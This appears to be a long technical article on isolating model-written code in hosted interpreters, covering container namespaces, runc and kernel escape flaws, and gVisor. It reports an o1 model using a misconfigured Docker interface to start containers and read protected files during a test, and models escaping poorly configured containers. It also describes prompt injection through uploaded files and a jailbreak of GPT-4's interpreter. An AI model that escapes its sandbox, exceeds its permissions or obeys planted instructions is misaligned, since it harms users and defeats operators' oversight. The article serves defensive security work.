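# Isolating code written by language models, and the documented attacks on hosted code interpreters

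## What a hosted interpreter does and what has to be protected

A hosted interpreter is a service that runs programs written by a language model on the provider's machines and returns the output to the model. OpenAI has offered one in ChatGPT since 2023, under names that include Code Interpreter and Data Analyst, and Anthropic offers one with Claude. Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, but a few lines of Python add up a column correctly every time, so users turn to the feature for calculations, charts and analysis of uploaded files.

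The provider thus runs code that no person has read, on its own hardware and often next to its customers' files. It confines the code to a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change, use up or contact. The protection depends on how firmly the sandbox separates the code from the host machine, how long the sandbox lasts, how much memory and processor time it allows, and which parts of the network the code can reach.

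### One request, from upload to answer

Sean Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a technical brief for the security company Trend Micro, describes how ChatGPT's interpreter worked in the spring of 2025. (Trend Micro published Park's accompanying article on 5 May 2025.) Park asked ChatGPT to list the processes running in its sandbox and provide the source code of the web application there, and he inferred the rest of the design from what he saw.

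Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks which products sell best. The upload starts a container, which is a group of Linux processes with its own view of files, processes and network. A small web application inside the container receives the spreadsheet and stores it in the folder /mnt/data.

The model now writes some Python to load the table and add up the sales. It runs nothing itself, since all it produces is text. OpenAI's API server, which stands between the user, the model and the sandbox, sends that text to the web application over a connection that both sides keep open. The web application passes it to a Jupyter kernel, a Python process that stays alive between one piece of code and the next and so still has the table in memory when more code arrives. (Despite the name, a Jupyter kernel is an ordinary program. The kernel of an operating system is something else, and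 "kernel" alone always means the latter here.)

Whatever the code prints, including any error message, goes back the same way. The API server adds it to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes more. The model may then answer the user or write more code. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Code Interpreter*, describes a model that keeps rewriting and rerunning a failed program until it succeeds, so one question can lead to many runs without human intervention.

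Everything that comes out of a sandbox needs to be checked as carefully as what goes in. In June 2024, Park uploaded an Excel file with a crafted hyperlink in one cell, and ChatGPT answered only that it could not display the reply. According to his reconstruction, the Jupyter kernel failed to parse the link, the web application forwarded the raw error, and the API server could not read the unexpected format. By December 2024 the same file produced a properly handled error, and *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* concludes from this that OpenAI had patched the flaw. Park did not show data leaking or foreign code running through this route, but he did show that a file's contents could disturb a server outside the sandbox.

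Claude's version works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the model issues shell commands and file edits, Anthropic's servers run them in a container, and the results return within the same request. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found in January 2026 that ChatGPT could now also run shell commands directly, use ten more programming languages, install public software packages through an OpenAI proxy and fetch files from the web with a separate tool. The container itself still could not open outside connections.

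### Kernel, system call, session, egress

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls the hardware, memory, files and processes. A Python program cannot read a disk by itself. To open the spreadsheet, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel checks whether the program is allowed to open that file. Programs also need system calls to start other programs and contact other machines. A program that only computes with its own memory can do no harm outside itself, except by using processor time that someone has to pay for, so the system call is a natural place to set up a barrier.

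Isolation also depends on which kernel handles the program's requests. Ordinary containers share the kernel of the host, the machine that runs them, so a flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the machine. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, has its own kernel, and gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's. Customers can't rely on product names to tell which arrangement they get. Park describes ChatGPT's sandbox as a Docker container, while OpenAI tells developers that a "container" in its API is "a fully sandboxed virtual machine".

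A session is the period in which one sandbox keeps its files and running processes for one user. Anything harmful that code leaves behind can last as long as the session. Park reports that ChatGPT sessions could last several hours before a reset. Developers who use OpenAI's interpreter through its API lose a container's data after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic saves an idle container after about five minutes and can restore it for up to 30 days after its creation.

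Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. A provider can block it or restrict it to an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. OpenAI's *Containers*, a reference page for the API, lists only these two settings for developers.

### Who may be behind harmful code

Often no attacker is involved when model-written code does damage. A model that misreads a request may delete the wrong folder or write a loop that never ends, and automatic retries can repeat the mistake. Hugging Face, which develops the open-source agent library smolagents, warns that malicious code does the same damage whether it runs by accident or on purpose.

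The attacker may also be a user, who can run code in the sandbox without tricking anyone because the service is meant to run users' code. Such a user may want other customers' data, free computing power, or a base for attacks on other machines. Park also considers someone who steals a user's password and can then read that user's conversations and, while the session lasts, take the uploaded documents. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the thief is logged in as the user.

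Hosted interpreters differ from older services for running code in that a third party without access to the user's account can influence what code runs. The third party can do this by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document, a web page or a tool's output so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. For example, if a spreadsheet cell contains an instruction and the Python code prints that cell, the request loop puts the instruction in the model's context beside the user's own words, and the next program may carry it out.

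*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that write and run code, found that attacks through tool output and conversation history succeeded more often than direct requests. But the test favored the attacker, because for some agents it replaced the model's program with a harmful one, which someone who can only plant text in a document cannot do. The result is better evidence that agents trust their own tools too readily than of how often malicious text planted in a spreadsheet would work.

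Harmful code can also arrive inside a software package. In a June 2025 article, Park examined how coding assistants invent plausible names for packages that do not exist, which lets an attacker publish malware under those names for others to install. Anthropic's container offers only libraries that Anthropic installed beforehand, so a running program cannot install such a package, but it also cannot use any other package that Anthropic left out. Lastly, a model may go beyond its instructions to complete its task, for example by working around a restriction.

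The sandbox cannot distinguish a mistaken program from a malicious one, because both make the same system calls with the same permissions. A sound design therefore treats both as hostile.

### Four ways a sandbox can fail

Attackers want users' conversations and documents. Park points out that they are rarely after the sandbox's own code and data, because these contain little that is sensitive. A provider must also protect its machines and its other customers, and a failure matters if it reaches any of these or the users' data.

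Escape to the host means that code leaves the sandbox and runs on the machine underneath. It is the most serious of the four because it can expose every sandbox on that machine and the provider's own systems. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) sorts the routes into wrong settings, excessive privileges, kernel flaws and weaknesses in the software that runs and manages containers. Isolation controls this risk by putting a stronger barrier between the code and the host's kernel and giving the code fewer privileges.

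Code can also read another session's data without escaping its sandbox, if two sessions share a disk or if a server hands out files without checking who requested them. The user whose data is read did nothing unusual and will probably never know. To prevent this, providers give each session its own sandbox, delete it when the session ends, and check ownership every time a file is requested.

Exfiltration is the movement of data out of a system to someone who is not entitled to it. In a hosted interpreter, the victim is usually the session's own user. The code must be allowed to read the user's spreadsheet to do its job, so isolating it from the host does not prevent exfiltration. The main control is on outbound traffic (egress). But data can still leave when the sandbox's network is blocked, because the program's output goes back to the model, which may have other tools that reach the internet.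 The provider has to control those tools as well.

Code can exhaust a host's resources without access to any secret. *Running in CIRCLE?* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of failure, describes how an interpreter can use up the processor, leak memory or fill the disk until the service stops responding. The provider pays for the machines, and other customers on the same hardware get slow or failed sessions. The remedy is to set hard limits on processor time, memory, disk space and the number of processes, which the host has to enforce from outside the sandbox.

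One harm doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. Park showed that a single planted instruction could leave a program running in the background of a ChatGPT session, where it replaced the links in every Word and Excel file the user added. The program didn't escape the sandbox or send data out of it, but the user got back altered documents. Code that is allowed to edit files can also damage them, so Park recommends limiting what keeps running and checking files before they are returned to the user.

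### Why the boundary is neither in Python nor in the model

The provider can reduce accidents by inspecting the Python code and rejecting anything dangerous, or by instructing the model not to write such code. Neither defence is a security boundary, meaning a barrier that holds even when everything inside it is hostile.

Python code is hard to filter because Python's objects are so connected. An ordinary object has attributes that lead to its class, from there to other classes, and sometimes to the functions the filter was meant to block. A program can also assemble a forbidden name while it runs, or decode its real instructions from encoded text.

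Hugging Face's smolagents library, for example, has its own restricted Python interpreter, which controls imports and built-in functions. NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, records that attackers could use functions on the approved list to get past the interpreter's static and dynamic checks and take over the host. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) then reported another bypass, in versions before 1.21.0, through the internal attributes just described. An attacker could exploit it by prompt injection. The library's reference page, *Python code executors*, now states that this interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor.

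Screening the user's request works no better than screening the code. Ba and colleagues tested the same kinds of attack on six models in three forms. Attacks succeeded in 48.4% of attempts when the request contained finished code, 55.6% when it gave plain instructions, and 62.5% when it described in words what the code should do. A filter that looks for suspicious syntax would miss these descriptions because they contain none.

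Instructions to the model are an unreliable safeguard. *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, a 2023 post by a self-described amateur in security, describes about 20 hours of trying to get GPT-4 to break its rules. The model claimed that it could not run system commands or read files outside certain folders, and then did both. The author never saw the model's instructions and suspected that it had made up at least a third of its rules, which is another reason not to rely on them. Newer models resist more, but the underlying weakness remains. In June 2026 Willison quoted researchers who attribute prompt injection to "role confusion", a model's failure to keep track of whose words it is reading. They expect defenders to keep patching one trick after another until models overcome role confusion.

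A commenter on the 2023 post, who said they had helped build ChatGPT's interpreter, wrote that readers had mistaken where the sandbox's boundaries were supposed to be: "They're not inside the Python interpreter, and they're not in the model." According to the commenter, the rules about folders were meant to guide the model and keep it from damaging its own workspace, while the lack of internet access was meant to protect other people.

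This is one person's comment on a forum, but OpenAI takes the same position in its official bug bounty terms. According to the terms, quoted in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (Willison, 2024), running code inside the sandbox is an intended feature, and only code that runs outside it counts as a finding. The 2023 post also records an encounter with the real boundary, without emphasizing it. OpenAI had removed the network command "ping" from the machine, and although GPT-4 readily ran an equivalent from a Python library, every attempt to connect to the internet failed.

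## Linux containers and the kernel they share

Before the first process in a Linux container starts, a program called a runtime uses the kernel to give that process a separate view of the system, remove most of its privileges and filter its system calls. Docker, which builds and runs containers, and Kubernetes, which manages them across many machines, both use a runtime called runc by default. Python and its libraries come from an image, a package of files that the runtime presents to the container as if it were a complete disk.

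### Three attempts by one script

Suppose a model writes a Python script that tries to open the host file /home/anna/taxes.pdf, list all running processes, and load a kernel module (code added to the kernel while it runs, usually to drive a device). On an unprotected host, a script with administrator rights would succeed at all three.

In a container, namespaces block the first two attempts. A namespace is a separate view of one kind of system resource. The script's mount namespace holds only the files from its image and any folders the provider has added, so the kernel reports that taxes.pdf doesn't exist. Its process namespace holds only the container's own processes, so the script can't list the host's processes. It can't stop them either, because it has no process IDs for them.

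Linux also has namespaces for the network and for users. A network namespace gives the container its own network connections, or none. A user namespace translates user identities, so that root, the administrator account, has its usual powers inside the container but is treated as an ordinary user outside it. Docker leaves user namespaces off unless the operator enables them, so the host's kernel normally treats root in a container as root.

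Namespaces do not stop the third attempt, loading a kernel module. The host and its containers share one kernel, so a module would change it for all of them. The container relies on reduced privileges instead. Linux divides the power of root into several dozen capabilities, such as the right to load modules or configure the network, and Docker withholds the most dangerous ones even from root. The script lacks the capability to load modules, so the kernel rejects the attempt.

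Seccomp would stop the script even earlier. This kernel feature checks each system call and some of its arguments against a list of rules before the kernel carries out the call. Docker's default rules reject the calls that load modules and many others that ordinary programs rarely make. Cgroups, a separate mechanism, limit how much processor time and memory the container can use.

### One kernel for every container

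The kernel enforces all these barriers, so an exploitable bug in the kernel code that a permitted system call runs can defeat them for every container on the host.

Researchers disclosed such a bug, known as Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), on 29 April 2026. Docker (2026) explains that it affected Linux kernels since 2017 and that the exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a patch. The bug is in the part of the kernel that lets programs use its encryption routines. Any program that could open a connection to those routines could change a few bytes in the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of recently read files in memory. The whole host shares this cache, so an attacker in one container could alter a program that the host or another container was about to run. This worked if the attacker's container and the target used the same underlying file, as containers built from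 the same image often do.

None of the three barriers stopped the attack, because the page cache has no namespace, the attack needed no special capability, and Docker's default seccomp rules allowed the connection.

Docker's first repair shows how hard it is to block one kind of connection with a system call filter. Version 29.4.2 blocked the encryption connection in seccomp. But Linux also has an older system call, socketcall, which can open any kind of connection and passes its arguments as a pointer to memory. Seccomp can't follow pointers, so Docker blocked socketcall entirely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 lifted that block and moved the rule to AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security modules that check an action when the kernel carries it out, whichever system call requested it. On hosts that run neither module, programs could still use socketcall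 to open the encryption connection until the operator patched the kernel.

Two more kernel escapes followed in May. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its Kubernetes service describe two ways to exploit the first, Dirty Frag. One required the code to make a system call named "unshare" to gain control over network settings. The default seccomp profile forbids that call, so containers with the profile were safe from this method unless their operator had granted them the network capability directly. The other method worked on Ubuntu machines but not on Google's own operating system, which doesn't include the vulnerable module. The second escape, Fragnesia, also affected only the Ubuntu machines. A design shouldn't depend on this kind of luck, and Google says it does "not recommend relying on containers as a security boundary".

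Such bugs may become easier to find. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that an AI system from the security company XBOW found another root exploit in kernel code that human reviewers had largely overlooked. The article also cites a count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. This figure overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug that might affect security, and most of these bugs can't be used to escape a container. XBOW's own bug requires the capability to administer the network, which a well-configured sandbox doesn't have.

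### Escapes through runc

The runtime is a second weak point. It usually has root privileges on the host while it assembles a container, and it handles files and paths that the container's image may control.

The flaw CVE-2024-21626 came from a host directory that runc left open. When a program opens a file or directory, the kernel gives it a numbered handle. OSV's *runc vulnerable to container breakout through process.cwd trickery and leaked fds* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that runc passed a handle to a host directory into the container's startup process. A malicious image could set its working directory, the folder in which a program starts, to this handle. The program then started in the host's file tree and could reach the rest of it.

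runc's developers had assumed that a process could no longer move to an outside directory once it had joined the container's namespaces. Version 1.1.12 checks this instead of assuming it, and refuses to start a program whose working directory lies outside the container. It also closes runc's internal handles just before the program starts, so that a similar leak in future should do no harm.

In one variant, code already running in a container could wait for an administrator's tool to start another program there in a chosen folder, and replace that folder with a link to the leaked handle. This matters especially for hosted interpreters, because a service that keeps a container open and sends in one program after another may start programs this way many times per session. The only general workaround offered by Aleksa Sarai, a SUSE engineer who helps maintain runc, was to run only trusted images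 and never start additional programs in a container. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, added that user namespaces and SELinux would reduce the damage but not prevent the escape.

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three related flaws in November 2025. All three involve /proc, a folder of virtual files through which the kernel reports its state and accepts settings. Some of these settings apply to the whole host. One names a program for the kernel to run, with full privileges and outside every container, when another program crashes.

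runc hides some of the sensitive files in /proc by placing the container's /dev/null, a device that is always empty, on top of them. GitLab's *runc container escape via "masked path" abuse due to mount race conditions* (2025) describes the first flaw, CVE-2025-31133: runc did not properly check that this /dev/null was genuine. An attacker who started several containers with shared folders could swap it for a link at the right moment, and runc would then attach the link's target, with permission to write to it. The patch verifies the device. It also closes a second gap, since runc had silently skipped the hiding step if the attacker deleted /dev/null altogether.

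CVE-2025-52565 uses the same method on the container's console device. CVE-2025-52881 affects how runc writes a process's AppArmor or SELinux label into /proc. After an earlier attack, the developers had made runc check that the destination was a real /proc file, but not that it was the right one. An attacker could redirect the write, leaving the process without its label or sending the data to a dangerous setting. Sarai acknowledges that the maintainers knew such an attack was possible and were still working on a fuller defence when the report arrived. runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix all three flaws.

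The attacks from November 2025 work only for someone who can start containers with custom mounts, which means choosing how files and folders are attached. A script inside a container that the provider configured can't carry out these attacks. According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), the danger is greatest where many users can define their own containers on shared machines. Hosted interpreters that accept customers' images fit this description. In June 2026 Google reported further flaws in containerd, the program that manages images and containers on its machines, including one that could let text in an image's settings run as a command on the host.

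### Settings that undo the isolation

An attacker doesn't need a bug if the operator has already turned off the container's protections. Docker's privileged mode, intended for containers that manage hardware, grants every capability, exposes the host's devices and turns off the seccomp filter. In this mode, the example script could load its module. It could also mount the host's disk and read Anna's tax file.

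Programs control Docker, which normally runs as root, through a file called the Docker socket. Developers sometimes mount the socket in a container so that a tool inside can start other containers. An interpreter that creates a sandbox for each session is a likely candidate for this setup. Any code that can write to the socket can start a new container with the host's whole disk attached. Marchand and colleagues describe a related case from 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker interface during a security test and used it to start containers and read protected files.

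The danger of mounting a host directory depends on what the directory contains. If the script can write to a directory of programs that the host runs later, it can plant a command there. Mounting the directory read-only prevents this, but the script can still read everything in it and print it into the model's context.

Running code in a container as root makes other mistakes worse. Without a user namespace, root in the container is also root on the host, so file permissions offer almost no protection once a host file becomes reachable. GitLab's advisory repeats the runc developers' view that it is "very difficult, if not impossible" to run an untrusted program safely as root.

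Marchand and colleagues found that recent models reliably escape from containers that have common configuration errors, and that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, has saturated their public benchmark.

### A hardened configuration

The settings below overlap on purpose, since each of them has failed against at least one kind of attack.

| Setting | Reason | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Current kernel and runtime | Only a patch removes a flaw; other settings make it harder to reach | Patches can arrive weeks after disclosure |
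| User namespace that leaves out the host's root | Root in the container cannot write to the host's settings in /proc | Would have reduced the damage from CVE-2024-21626, not prevented it |
| Ordinary user instead of root | File permissions still protect the host if another barrier fails | Copy Fail needed no root rights |
| "No new privileges" | The script cannot become root by starting a program that runs with root's rights | Does not help if the script starts as root |
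| No capabilities | The script cannot load modules or reconfigure the network | Many kernel bugs need no capability |
| Default seccomp profile | Blocks rarely used system calls, including the one that Dirty Frag needed on one route | Cannot inspect arguments behind a pointer |
| AppArmor or SELinux | Covers routes that seccomp cannot inspect | CVE-2025-52881 bypassed both |
| Read-only image, one writable session folder | The script cannot tamper with Python or its libraries | The user's uploads remain exposed |
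| Image and mounts fixed by the provider | Denies attackers the custom mounts that the runc flaws of 2025 required | The provider must keep the image itself free of malware |
| Rootless runtime | A flaw in runc yields only the rights of the account that started it | Does not protect against kernel bugs |

Privileged mode, the Docker socket and all host folders except the session's own have no place in this configuration.

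The user namespace deserves the most attention because operators often leave it out. In its advisory, GitLab describes it as one of the best protections against escapes and sees little reason to avoid it on Linux 5.12 or later. Operators can place a container in a user namespace and use seccomp to stop the code inside from creating another. This addresses some administrators' concern that attackers can exploit kernel bugs by creating their own user namespaces, as in Dirty Frag.

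The seccomp profile may not be active on Kubernetes. In its bulletins, Google treats it as the default in the Autopilot version of its service, but advises other customers whose containers must run as root to select the profile themselves and turn off privilege escalation.

### When a container is enough

A hardened container is a reasonable choice for one person who runs model-written code on their own machine, if the machine holds no secrets. The most likely harm is a mistake by the model, and namespaces contain mistakes well. An attacker who escaped the container would find little to steal and no other customers to attack. A work laptop with saved passwords and company documents doesn't meet this condition. The secrets would be at risk there because a spreadsheet from a stranger could contain instructions for the model.

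A container isn't enough when many customers share a host. An attacker with an account can try one kernel bug after another, and a single success exposes everyone on the machine. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* lists cases with higher exposure, including companies that run users' code and AI agents that execute code they have written.

Even fast patching leaves containers exposed between the announcement of a kernel flaw and its fix. Google announced the Fragnesia vulnerability on 14 May 2026 and listed the corrected versions for its Ubuntu machines on 16 July, nine weeks later. Containers in GKE Sandbox, which puts either gVisor or a microVM between the code and the host's kernel, were not vulnerable to Copy Fail, Dirty Frag or Fragnesia.

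## gVisor, a second kernel between the code and the host

gVisor is a container runtime that answers a program's system calls with a kernel of its own, the Sentry, which runs on the host as an ordinary program. An attack such as Copy Fail needs a direct route into the host's kernel, and a program inside gVisor doesn't have one. Google released gVisor as open source in 2018. Its developers write the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C.

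An operator installs gVisor's runtime, runsc, in place of runc and keeps using Docker or Kubernetes with the same images. According to gVisor's *Blog*, the developers announced on 2 October 2026 that the project will move from Google to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also oversees Kubernetes.

### One file read, step by step

If the model's script reads /mnt/data/sales.csv, Python first makes the same "open" system call as on any Linux machine, but gVisor intercepts it and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry finds the file in its record of the sandbox's folders and checks whether the script may open it. But the file's contents are on the host's disk, and no host files are visible to the Sentry.

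The Sentry gets access to files through the Gofer, a separate process outside the sandbox that has slightly more privileges but sees only the container's files. In the original design, the Sentry sent the Gofer a request whenever it needed to access the disk. This was slow, so since 2023 the Gofer has by default given the Sentry a handle to each folder tree that belongs to the container. The Sentry then uses the handle to open sales.csv itself. It can't use the handle to reach the rest of the host's files or follow a malicious link out of the container (Ranjan, 2023, *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*).

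When Python makes a "read" call, the Sentry receives it, issues its own read to the host and gives the data to Python. The Sentry passes no system call straight through, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, so the script never chooses the details of the host call. Many calls need nothing from the host. If the script asks for its process ID, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table.

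The newer file design, directfs, gives up some protection for speed. Under the old design, gVisor could block the Sentry from opening any host file. Now the Sentry's seccomp filter must allow the system calls that open and change files, and the Sentry needs the same file privileges as the Gofer. If an attacker took over the Sentry, Linux's file isolation would have to confine them to the container's files.

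Operators can turn directfs off. Dangerzone's developers did so because their program, which makes suspicious documents safe to open, didn't need the speed (*Commit graph*, 2024). They had to undo the change for three weeks because it caused trouble on Tails, a privacy-focused version of Linux. The same choice could be reasonable for a hosted interpreter that opens only a few uploads per session.

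### How gVisor intercepts a call

gVisor's default method, systrap, uses seccomp to redirect calls. When the script makes a system call, the filter makes the host's kernel send the script's thread a signal instead of carrying out the call. The signal starts a small routine that gVisor has placed in the process. The routine writes the details of the call into memory that it shares with the Sentry, and the Sentry does the work.

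Signals are fairly slow, so gVisor also rewrites the program while it runs. On x86 processors, the two instructions that usually make a system call occupy seven bytes, just enough for a jump to gVisor's routine. Bogomolov explains in *Releasing Systrap* (2023) that once gVisor has replaced these instructions with the jump, later calls from the same place in the program skip both the filter and the signal.

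The alternative uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. The processor's virtualization hardware then catches the calls, and the Sentry acts as the guest's operating system. Unlike a normal virtual machine, this setup does not emulate devices. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical servers and systrap on servers that are themselves virtual machines, as most rented cloud servers are. An older method, ptrace, used Linux's debugging interface. It was so slow that systrap replaced it in 2023, but many published benchmarks were run with ptrace and make gVisor look slower than it is now.

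### The barrier behind the Sentry

The Sentry is a large program, and its developers assume that someone will eventually take it over, so they confine it as strictly as they can. It runs in its own user namespace with minimal capabilities, and its seccomp filter normally blocks it from starting programs or opening network connections on the host. An attacker who controls the Sentry still needs a second exploit against Linux, and the gVisor project's introduction for security researchers notes that the two kernels share no code.

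*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while needing only 55 host calls itself. Both numbers have changed since, and directfs has added file calls to those the Sentry makes to the host. The seccomp filter also adds overhead, because the host's kernel must check every call the Sentry makes against it (Perot, 2024, *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*).

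An exploit for a flaw in Linux's network code shows how the layers work together. It used the loopback interface, through which a machine sends network traffic to itself. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that the Sentry has its own network software, so loopback traffic never reaches the host. Even if the Sentry had contained the same flaw, the attacker would have gained control of only the Sentry.

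justi.cz (2018) reported a flaw in gVisor that let an unprivileged process read and change the memory of other processes in the same sandbox, including those running as root. The flaw did not allow an escape to the host, so it would have been almost harmless where each session had its own sandbox, but serious where a provider put two customers in one.

Vulners' *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability* describes a flaw in the second barrier, the seccomp filter. The filter let the Sentry rename files while the host's file tree was still visible to it, so an attacker who had already taken over the Sentry could have renamed files on the host. The Sentry's view of the host is now empty, which guards against this kind of mistake in the filter.

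A more recent flaw affected runsc, which needs root privileges to set up a sandbox's network. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail*, it kept root-like permissions for too long after starting, and unprivileged users could reach restricted files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) lists versions before 20240325.0 as vulnerable. The corrected version, dated 25 March 2024, was a year old when the entry appeared in March 2025.

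Two other flaws did less damage. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor* lists one that let a root user inside a sandbox crash that sandbox, which mainly disrupts the attacker's own session. vuln.today's *Gvisor* lists another that let outsiders predict some of the port numbers in a sandbox's network traffic.

### What gVisor leaves exposed

gVisor protects the host's kernel, but the script can still read every file that the provider places in the sandbox and send it anywhere the network permits. The project leaves network rules and limits on memory and processor time to the host's own mechanisms. Google Cloud warns that any database or other service the sandbox can reach needs its own protection, since an attacker may try to break out through it.

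gVisor also leaves a gap for side-channel attacks such as Spectre, which work out secrets from tiny effects of other programs' activity on the processor, without a suspicious system call. Code in gVisor runs directly on the processor, so the Sentry can't detect these attacks, and the host's kernel and the hardware have to defend against them. On Google's service, gVisor uses a Linux feature that controls which programs may share a processor core at the same time. By default, Google also turns off Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs share a core, on Intel machines. gVisor's *Resource Model* notes that shared memory leaves room for side channels too, because several sandboxes may use the same copy of a file in the host's memory.

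Bugs in the host calls that the Sentry still makes are also dangerous. For example, when one process in the sandbox waits for data from another, the Sentry may have to call the host kernel to put a thread to sleep. The attacker can trigger this call but can't write its arguments, so a bug there is harder but not impossible to exploit.

Graphics processors widen this gap because gVisor relays requests for them to the host's own driver, as gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains. Google warns that gVisor doesn't mitigate every flaw in NVIDIA's drivers. An interpreter that only analyzes spreadsheets is safer without a graphics processor.

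gVisor can protect the host only from containers that run in it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in containerd might start a container with the ordinary runtime instead, so operators need to patch the software that manages containers as promptly as they patch gVisor.

### Measured costs

A script that multiplies large tables of numbers runs at full speed, because gVisor doesn't intercept ordinary processor instructions. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for computation or for access to memory that the program already has. Allocating new memory is slower, since the Sentry has to help provide it. In 2019, Young and colleagues measured allocation at 40% of the normal rate.

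Each system call takes longer under gVisor. Tan and He (2021), in *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant*, timed one of the simplest, the request for a process ID, at 62 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on plain Linux, 830 with gVisor's KVM method and 6,249 with ptrace. The gap is smaller on hosts that use a common defence against processor attacks, where plain Linux took 236 nanoseconds. Bogomolov's charts show that systrap is much faster than ptrace.

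In practice, these delays usually slow applications only slightly. Tan and He work for Ant Group, a Chinese payment company that had more than 100,000 gVisor instances in production by 2021. They report that 70% of Ant's applications lost less than 1% of their performance and another 25% lost less than 3%. But Ant's engineers had tuned gVisor for their own applications, so a provider that installs the standard version may see larger losses.

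Slow file access was gVisor's weak point for years. In 2019, Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file took 2.4 microseconds (millionths of a second) with runc, 28.4 with gVisor when the file was in the Sentry's own memory, and 518 when the Sentry had to go through the Gofer. Python libraries usually took two to four times as long to load from the host's files, which matters for an interpreter that loads several of them before it reads the first cell.

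The developers have since rebuilt most of this. Google Cloud reports that looking up a file three folders deep used to take at least three requests and now takes one, thanks to a new file layer and Gofer protocol. In May 2023, gVisor began to keep a container's changes to its image inside the sandbox. Ranjan (2023) reports in *Rootfs Overlay* that this cut the time for an artificial stress test from 262.79 seconds to 3.18 and halved gVisor's overhead when compiling a real C++ library. Directfs followed in June, and Ranjan found that a set of realistic workloads took 12% less time with it.

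The most recent figures come from a healthcare company's AI agents. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor made reading a file from start to end take about 20 to 40% longer and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. Neither delay added much to the agents' response time, because the language model took between 0.5 and 3 seconds to answer. Google Cloud gives a start-up time of less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor, compared with one to two seconds for the microVMs it offers.

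Disk benchmarks need particular caution. In August 2026 a user reported on the project's mailing list, in a message titled *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, that gVisor appeared five to six times faster than runc. An extra layer of software shouldn't speed up a disk. gVisor may have served the data from memory while runc read it from the disk. Providers will learn more by timing their own typical sessions.

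### A numerical job and a package installation

A simple formula predicts which jobs will suffer:

total time = time without gVisor + number of system calls × extra cost per call

With Tan and He's figures for KVM, gVisor adds 830 − 62 = 768 nanoseconds to each system call. If a numerical job computes for 10 seconds and makes 20,000 system calls, mostly to load its libraries and data, gVisor adds 20,000 × 768 nanoseconds, or about 0.015 seconds, which is too little to notice.

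Suppose a package installation takes 4 seconds on plain Linux and makes a million system calls, because it unpacks thousands of small files. By the same formula, gVisor adds 0.77 seconds, or 19%. This underestimates the delay because the formula treats every call like the simplest one. If 40,000 of the calls open and close 20,000 files, then by Young and colleagues' measurements each file takes an extra 26 microseconds inside the Sentry, or about 516 through the Gofer of 2019.

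| Job | Without gVisor | Extra time | Total | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical job | 10 s | 0.015 s | 10.02 s | 0.15% |
| Installation, all calls at the simplest price | 4 s | 0.77 s | 4.77 s | 19% |
| Installation, files inside the Sentry | 4 s | 1.26 s | 5.26 s | 31% |
| Installation, files through the 2019 Gofer | 4 s | 11.05 s | 15.05 s | 276% |

The job sizes are invented and the two sets of measurements come from different machines, so only the rough proportions are meaningful. They explain why the developers put so much work into file handling. They also suggest that providers should install popular packages in the image beforehand, so that users don't have to wait for them to install in every session.

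### Who runs generated code in gVisor

OpenAI used gVisor to isolate model-written code two years before ChatGPT had an interpreter. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a model that wrote Python functions. The researchers evaluated Codex by running its programs against tests, and they wanted to stop these programs from changing the host, remaining on it after the test, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. They used gVisor to protect the host and firewall rules to block all network connections except those that controlled the experiment.

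The paper describes a research system, so it is no evidence of what ChatGPT's interpreter runs on today.

Anthropic uses gVisor for claude.ai, according to a company post that Willison (2026) reports on in an article of the same title, *How we contain Claude across products*. Claude Code, which runs on a developer's computer, relies on restrictions built into the operating system, and Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine. Anthropic combines these barriers with limits on outgoing traffic.

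Google uses gVisor for its own services and sells it to customers as part of GKE Sandbox. Customers can't run privileged containers in gVisor, and programs such as ping, which build their own network packets, fail unless the customer grants them an extra capability. Google suggests microVMs instead for programs that need the full Linux kernel or make very many small system calls.

### The compatibility failures Tencent found

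The Sentry has to implement every Linux feature that a program uses, and programs can depend on surprisingly small details. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper that introduces a rival tool, says this causes problems for build tools.

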